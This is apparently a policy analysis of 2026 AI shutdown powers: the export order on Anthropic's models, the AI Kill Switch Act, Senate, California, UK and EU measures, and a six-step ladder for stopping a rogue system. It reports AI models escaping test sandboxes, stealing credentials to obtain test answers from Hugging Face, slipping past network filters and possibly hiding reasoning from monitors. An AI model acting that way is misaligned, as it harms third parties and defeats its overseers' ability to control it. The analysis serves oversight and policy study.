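Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because it had few users and they were already vetted. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

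### How serious was the flaw?

Most of the government's account comes from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts his version with Anthropic's. Sacks said the flaw could help somebody operate a cyber weapon. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export controls were a last resort. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

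Anthropic says nobody gave it a genuine chance to cooperate before the order. By its account, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

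Anthropic ran these tests itself, when it badly wanted its product back, but it did get some outside support. It showed the research paper to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert, who concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

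Amazon's report doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which never had Fable 5's full safeguards and went only to selected partners. One possible reason is a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this claim comes from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

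Both sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about the order, because officials might apply either of two standards that Hoefer describes. They could ask how much a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, which would make Anthropic's comparison with weaker models a strong defence. Or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if rival models have it too. The second standard is easier to apply, and Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for it, because a government can't take back a capability once it has spread. But officials who applied it consistently would also have restricted GPT-5.5, so it doesn't justify an order against one company.

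### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department's licensing powers come from the Export Administration Regulations, which it issues under a 2018 law. Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, a company can export technology without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague at the next desk, that counts as an export to India.

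Normally the department would have to publish a new rule to require a licence. But it can also require one for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter to Anthropic on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis odd. Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order applied equally to Canadians and Britons. He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

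On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that goes with the second power. They also asked for the technical evidence and asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls removed. One of the four, Ted Lieu, became lead sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act weeks later, so he was not opposed to shutdown powers in general.

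The strength of the government's legal case depends on what it was trying to control. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

Export law fits the model's weights best, because anyone who receives a copy of them has the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling their export would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people the company needed to repair the flaw. A Biden-era rule had put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

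The government could also try to control dangerous outputs. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, its answer might count as technology. This would support a ban on particular kinds of answers, or even a wider ban if Anthropic could not filter them out. But Lutnick's letter did not name any kind of output or any controlled item.

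The export rules fit remote use least well, although remote use is what the order stopped. A user of Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

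The department's best reply is probably based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can rebuild much of Fable 5 this way, giving it access begins to look like a transfer of technology. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models, which supports the government's argument. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, but the regulations still exclude that version from the deemed export rule. The analogy is good but imperfect, since distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing source code.

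The House has also acted as if existing law did not cover remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Members would have had little reason to pass it if the Commerce Department already had this power. But the vote reflects only one chamber's view, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

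Even a weak legal basis can be hard to challenge. The 2018 law exempts export control decisions from the usual rules for suing federal agencies. A company has to show that the department went beyond its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable.

### Who lost access?

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Most of those people could go back to an older Claude model or use a competitor's. Businesses had more to lose if they had built their work around Fable 5, but they had only had three days to do so.

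Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued the US government over losing access to Anthropic's Fable model. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), the company calls the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argues that it could never catch up in such a fast-moving market. No court has tested that claim, and it sounds exaggerated because the tool had been on sale for less than a week.

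The order also affected people who defend computer systems against attack. Partners in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of allies. American organisations regained access under the approval of 26 June, but Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners on 30 June. Nobody appears to have published a count of vulnerabilities that went unrepaired in the meantime. The effect may have been modest, because partners could still use Anthropic's older models.

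Politicians in allied countries noticed the cutoff. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

One effect that outlasted the order was a change to Anthropic's privacy policy, which now says the company may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If the government issues a similar order, the company might be able to exclude only foreigners and keep serving Americans, but everyone might then have to prove their nationality to use a chatbot.

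Legion filed its suit in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the order exceeded the government's powers under both the 2018 export law and a separate emergency powers law. The emergency law bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which Legion says include the model and its answers.

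The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case had been reported by early December. A court may now dismiss the case as moot, with nothing left to decide. Legion could respond that the government might impose similar controls on it again and lift them before a judge could review them. If that argument fails, the government can avoid a ruling by keeping its orders short. The department also appears not to have since issued a general rule on when it would restrict a model.

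### Did the government single out Anthropic?

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before its release, mainly for its hacking abilities. The order expressly does not require a license. CEPA complains that Anthropic had followed this process and that both the US and British governments had examined Fable 5 before launch. This is slightly too generous to Anthropic, because the US government had not yet published any procedures for the review or standards for Fable 5 to meet.

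After the June order, developers have good reason to doubt that the review is voluntary. A company that declines it knows that the Commerce Department may impose a licence by letter the day after launch. As the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious flaws, and supply staff and computing power for government tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These commitments resemble licence conditions, though Congress never set them.

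The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, DW reports. This is some evidence that officials were worried about hacking in general and not only about Anthropic. But this was a request made before a wide release, while Anthropic received an order after one.

People suspected a grudge because Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply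 chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do any business with it. In early March the Pentagon made formal designations under two laws, which allowed two courts to reach opposite results.

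The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The designation also failed to meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, written after it had taken two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging.

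On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse national security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for basing key parts of their reading of the law on a dictionary, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed several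 rulings of this kind since 2018.

The designation restricted what the government and its contractors may buy, and ordinary customers kept Claude throughout, whereas the June order cut off everyone. The cases also differ in whether Anthropic could switch the model off remotely, which matters for any shutdown power. The California court found that Anthropic had no back door into the version of Claude that the Pentagon ran, so the company could not have switched that version off. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it controlled customers' access.

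In a national security directive of 5 June, Trump said that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American personnel depend on. Just Security points out that a week later his administration made Anthropic cut off allied governments in this way.

It remains unproven that the June order was retaliation. Hegseth celebrated it publicly, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But Hegseth does not run the Commerce Department, and officials had Amazon's report. No court has examined the motive for the June order, and the California ruling covers only the government's actions in February and March.

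### Why the order worked

The order took effect within hours because Anthropic obeyed it and switched the models off that night. The company complied although it called the order a misunderstanding and said that the same standard, applied to every developer, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic had strong reasons to comply. A wilful breach of export control law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market flotation a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and few investors would want shares in a company openly defying a national security order. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better to negotiate than to sue. This makes sense for a single company, but if every developer does it, no court will ever decide whether the government has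 this power.

Lutnick's letter could not shut down the models without the developer's cooperation. If the developer had refused, the government would have had to ask a judge to enforce the order, or prosecute. The company would have argued that answering a question over the internet is not an export, and that defence might well have succeeded.

Even an emergency ruling can take weeks. In the Pentagon dispute, the Washington appeals court took four weeks to refuse to suspend the designation while the case went on, which is longer than the 18 days the June controls lasted. A company that obeys an unlawful order could therefore lose its product for weeks before any judge intervenes. But if it defies a lawful order, a dangerous model might stay online for weeks.

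The order also did not require Anthropic to stop running either model. The company could lawfully have kept running both for its American staff. A nationality rule makes some sense as a guard against misuse by foreign hackers, but it would not stop a model that was breaking into other computers on its own.

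## Who would be allowed to order a shutdown under the proposed laws?

A month after the order against Anthropic, two AI models did break into another company's computers on their own. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found and used an unknown flaw in the software that supplied their code packages to get online. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers, broke in with stolen login details and further flaws, and took the answers from its database.

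The damage seems to have been small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Its security team had already begun containing the intrusion when OpenAI got in touch, and OpenAI later deactivated the prototype. The two companies ended the incident without a government order. If they had been unable or unwilling to do so, officials would have had to improvise, as they did with the export rules in June.

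### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted companies to have a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI, though people who support a kill switch may still disagree about who should control it.

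The bill before the US House of Representatives would cover a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company need not have developed the model, so a cloud company that earned enough from running someone else's model could also qualify.

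Whether a model meets the $100 million test depends on the price of computing. At $3 an hour per accelerator, $100 million rents 10,000 accelerators for about 139 days. If the price halved, the same training run would cost $50 million and the model would fall outside the definition, though it would be just as dangerous. The Homeland Security Secretary could correct for this, because the bill requires yearly updates to the definitions of covered companies and systems.

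Lieu says the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them a "difficult problem" and did not rule out adding them to the bill later.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, as well as stop a whole system.

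It would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving customers who depend on it to an earlier version. The department's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would be due three months after the binding rules, though it seems the standards should come first.

The bill also excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown switch failed in an emergency might therefore avoid a penalty by repairing it a few weeks later.

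### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could order a company to act after any of four kinds of "covered incident":

- **Resisting shutdown:** sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- **Serious harm:** conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- **Concealment:** the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
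- **Loss of control:** the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the department. The draft lets CISA change the definitions of covered companies and systems but not of covered incidents, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers.

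The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but could issue the order even if both objected. The bill does not require the president to declare an emergency or a judge to approve the order. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records of what the system did, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this, by inspecting the site if necessary.

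Unlike the 2010 cyber bill and Australia's law, H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date for a shutdown order. It also sets no conditions for restarting the model, so a model could stay off until the Secretary withdrew the order or a court intervened. The Secretary must report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

The department also might not hear of an incident quickly, because a company would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. The Secretary could act sooner on other information, but only if someone else noticed the problem.

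### Seven days to appeal, at $20 million a day

If the Secretary orders a company to shut down a model at noon on 1 March, the company has 48 hours, until noon on 3 March, to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If it asks at the deadline, the Secretary has until noon on 8 March to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The model must stay off throughout, because asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

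The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, by 30 April. The court has no deadline for ruling, and it took weeks over Anthropic's emergency request in the Pentagon dispute. The bill does not say that a company must go to the Secretary first. But under ordinary administrative law, a company that has asked an agency to reconsider often has to wait for the answer before it can sue, so the quickest route may be to skip the Secretary and ask the court for an emergency suspension.

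A company that defied the order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. Other violations, such as never building the switch, carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. Defying the order for a week would cost at most $140 million. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, obeying it for a week would cost about $960 million in revenue ($50 billion × 7 / 365) if the order covered everything the company sold. By this measure, defying the order costs less than obeying it once annual revenue from the affected models exceeds $7.3 billion ($20 million × 365).

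For the smallest company the bill covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, one day's penalty would equal about 15 days of revenue. The fine would therefore deter small developers far more than OpenAI or Google. Congress could fix this by setting the fine as a percentage of revenue.

In addition to the fine, the department could ask the Attorney General to sue for a court order, and managers who ignored the order would risk being held in contempt. But the bill itself contains no criminal penalties, whereas individuals can go to prison for violating the export law that Anthropic obeyed in June.

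### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems that the attack caused. But the draft Lieu posted is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the attack can hardly have shaped its wording. This may explain why the bill fits the attack so awkwardly.

OpenAI earns far more than $500 million a year, but the bill counts only revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol would not be covered, because a model launched in 2026 earned nothing in 2025. Every new model would be exempt until at least the following January, including its first months, when people know least about its flaws. A court might well reject that reading because it defeats the purpose of the bill, and the Secretary could settle the matter by rule.

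Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes the bill to cover only systems that a company offers to third parties, which would exclude the prototype because OpenAI never offered it to anybody. The bill can also be read more broadly, because its definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of the computing power used to develop the system. If OpenAI qualifies because of its other products, it might have to be able to stop any system that meets that definition, including an unreleased one.

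The exclusion for testing is the bigger obstacle, because the attack began during a structured test. The department could argue that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a "controlled environment", which the models had left. OpenAI could reply that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", and that the models were still working on the problem it had set them. The Secretary could not settle this dispute by issuing a rule.

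The department would also have to show which kind of incident had taken place. The known damage is far below $100 million, and OpenAI has not reported that the models resisted a shutdown. Loss of control fits best, since the models got around the limits on their internet access. But the definition is mainly about unintended goals, and OpenAI says the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. That was roughly the goal OpenAI had given them, though it had not intended the means they used.

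A good reason to exclude tests is that developers would have an incentive to test less, or to avoid the most revealing tests, if a bad result could lead to a shutdown order. Limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would avoid most of this problem and still allow a shutdown order if an AI system escaped.

An order also requires that an incident "has occurred". The draft mentions credible risk only in its provisions on the measures companies might have to prepare, not in those giving the Secretary the power to issue orders. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described a broader power in praising the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

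This limit is looser than it sounds, because concealment and resistance to shutdown count as incidents even if nobody gets hurt. The Secretary could stop a model that had hidden a hacking ability from its monitors, even if it had not yet attacked anyone. But developers often discover such behaviour in tests, where it would not count as an incident.

Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the June order. Based on the published facts, the bill would not have authorised that order, because a weakness in a model's safeguards, like the one in Fable 5, is not one of the four incidents. The bill leaves the export rules unchanged, so the Commerce Department could use them again and avoid the bill's limits.

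### The Senate's two approaches

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also wants developers to build a kill switch, but would let them decide whether to use it. On 16 September he tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay.

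Paul has a point about broad duties, but a revenue or computing threshold like those in H.R. 9917 would exclude most medical software. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes his other objection, that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry on the Senate floor in one day. This is a good argument against passing the bill that way, but it does not show that the bill is bad.

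Because the bill never came to a vote, its failure should carry much less weight in court than Congress's rejection of a seizure power did in the *Youngstown* steel case. One senator's objection to a switch that companies would control is very weak evidence of whether Congress would let a president order a shutdown.

Kennedy's approach would have been enough in July, when OpenAI wanted to stop its own models. It would do nothing about a company that kept a dangerous model running because customers were paying for it, or because its managers disagreed with the government about the danger. But officials would find it hard to abuse. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy thought it was the only feasible idea in the near term.

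On 24 September Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same title. His press release, which Targeted News Service carried, describes the same basic duty to install an emergency switch.

A third group of senators is working on a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on the talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. The draft would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

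Blocking a release does less damage than a recall because no customer depends on the model yet. But it would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype and the models attacked from inside the company. The negotiators were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. They had published no text by mid-September.

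None of these proposals had become law by early December. In September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner said of the delay, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

Lieu's position has improved since then. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, and they will control the House from January. He wants his bill passed before this Congress ends, but in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it lapses, he can reintroduce it and could correct the problems with testing and revenue.

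### California and the courts

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September, before Congress had acted. Its kill switch idea comes from SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed. That bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", including stopping a model's training, before they began training it. SB 1047 would thus have covered unreleased prototypes much more clearly than H.R. 9917 does.

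An executive order can direct state agencies and influence what they buy, but it cannot create a new power to shut down a private company's model. Newsom would need an existing law or a new one to order such a shutdown. His term ends in January 2027, and the next governor can withdraw the order.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents. They normally have 15 days, as in Lieu's bill, but only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lieu could usefully add the 24-hour deadline to his bill.

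The Senate draft would override some state rules, as would the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, the House bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan published a summary on 19 November under which states could keep stricter laws, but no new bill text had followed. Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum that states may exceed.

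A lawsuit could lead to a halt without a new law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

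The request goes further than any of the kill switch bills, which do not restrict training, and it is unlikely to succeed. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and a possible future catastrophe has not yet caused such a loss. A non-profit can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to divert staff and money to respond to the practice. Even then, the judge would have to decide that developing frontier models is unfair or unlawful when Congress and California's legislature have both allowed it. No ruling had been reported by early December.

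### Britain

American proposals worry governments whose citizens and companies rely on American models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. Under H.R. 9917, a shutdown order could cut off a British hospital as well as an American one, and the Secretary would not have to consult any foreign government.

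In the UK, a proposed amendment backed by campaigners would have given ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres during an AI emergency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*).

The Cabinet Office is right that a minister who closed every data centre in Britain would not stop a model running in Virginia. Closing them would also disconnect banks, shops and public services that had nothing to do with the emergency. But these are better arguments for using the power rarely than for not having it, since an AI system might one day run a dangerous operation from a British site.

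Ministers already have emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. These regulations can ban specified activities and allow officials to requisition property. They expire after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within a week of receiving them. Unlike H.R. 9917, the Act applies when an emergency is "about to occur". It is uncertain whether the Act would work against an AI system, because ministers have never used these powers, even during the covid-19 pandemic, and would have to write the regulations while the emergency unfolded.

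On 30 November, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

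Such a compact could commit governments to keeping AI under human control without settling who may order a shutdown. Each country would still need a law giving someone that power. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so Britain may not have such a law for some time.

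### The European Union

The European Commission already has the kind of power Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can tell a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A July 2026 amendment delayed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but left this power in place.

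The Commission would usually start by demanding documents or evaluating the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this by warning of a serious risk. The Commission may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments and the Commission can make them binding. The Act does not require the dialogue, so the Commission could act faster in an emergency, but the procedure looks better suited to an investigation lasting months than to a model that is already attacking computers.

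The EU calls its measures requests, but a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the maximum is $1.5 billion, the same amount that 75 days of noncompliance would cost under H.R. 9917. The company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. As in Lieu's bill, a challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, but the judges can suspend it.

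The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, a gap much like the one in H.R. 9917. The Commission could probably restrict GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI sold it in Europe, but not a prototype that OpenAI kept in its own laboratory. A recall would cover only the EU, so Americans could keep using the model.

The Commission does not appear to have publicly restricted or recalled a model yet. This may be weak evidence about the power, which was only four months old in early December.

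### The proposals in December 2026

| Measure | Who decides | When | How a company can contest it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | US Homeland Security Secretary | After a covered incident outside testing | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days; no automatic suspension | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy and Kean) | The company, under Kennedy's bill | When the company chooses | No government order to contest | Paul blocked Kennedy's on 16 September; Kean introduced his on 24 September |
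| Senate draft | US government; extent of its power undecided | Before release of a model it judges unsafe | Federal court | Not passed; no text by mid-September |
| California executive order | No new shutdown authority | Depends on the rules that agencies write | Depends on the rules | Issued on 18 September |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | A judge | If developing frontier models breaks California law | Appeal | Filed on 12 November; no reported ruling |
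| British data centre amendment | Ministers | As a last resort | Not known | Government rejected it in September |
| Manchester Compact | Each country's own law | Not specified | Not specified | Britain will seek agreement in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | When necessary and appropriate, for models on the EU market | EU courts; no automatic suspension | Enforceable since 2 August |

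## Could a shutdown order stop an AI system in practice?

A shutdown order has no effect until somebody notices the incident, identifies the system causing it, finds the computers it runs on and reaches a person who can switch them off. If that person refuses, the government needs a way to compel them, and afterwards somebody has to check that the system has stopped. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. They conclude that the US government could not currently cut the electricity to an escaped AI system lawfully and fast enough to stop it.

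### Detecting the incident and finding the system

An accident at OpenAI shows that detecting a problem and stopping a model can take hours, even for the company that built it. On 20 September 2026, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

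OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that the company resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains these models offline, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

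OpenAI's procedures also leave time for human judgement. Fortune (2026) reports that, under rules OpenAI announced in August, monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the run. Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and a pause, even if everything works. Detection is also uncertain, partly because the monitors read the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI says its training reduces the chance that models will learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

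Governments may not learn of an incident until long after it happens. In June, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September, by which time an emergency order would have been pointless.

A victim who notices an attack may see only an unfamiliar internet address, which could belong to a cloud server, a hijacked computer or a person using an AI model. Each requires a different response. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the criminal's internet address or their access to the model. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, officials may need companies that have never worked together to take several broader measures at once.

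### The six steps from monitoring to cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the costliest and least precise at the end.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily or cancel its login details | Developer or cloud company | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
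| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre operator | Officials must reach many companies, may miss a connection, and have only untested or unsuitable legal powers |
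| 6. Cut grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The first two steps already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite signs from tests that AI agents may be able to avoid monitoring, and note that agents have used accounts their operators did not know about.

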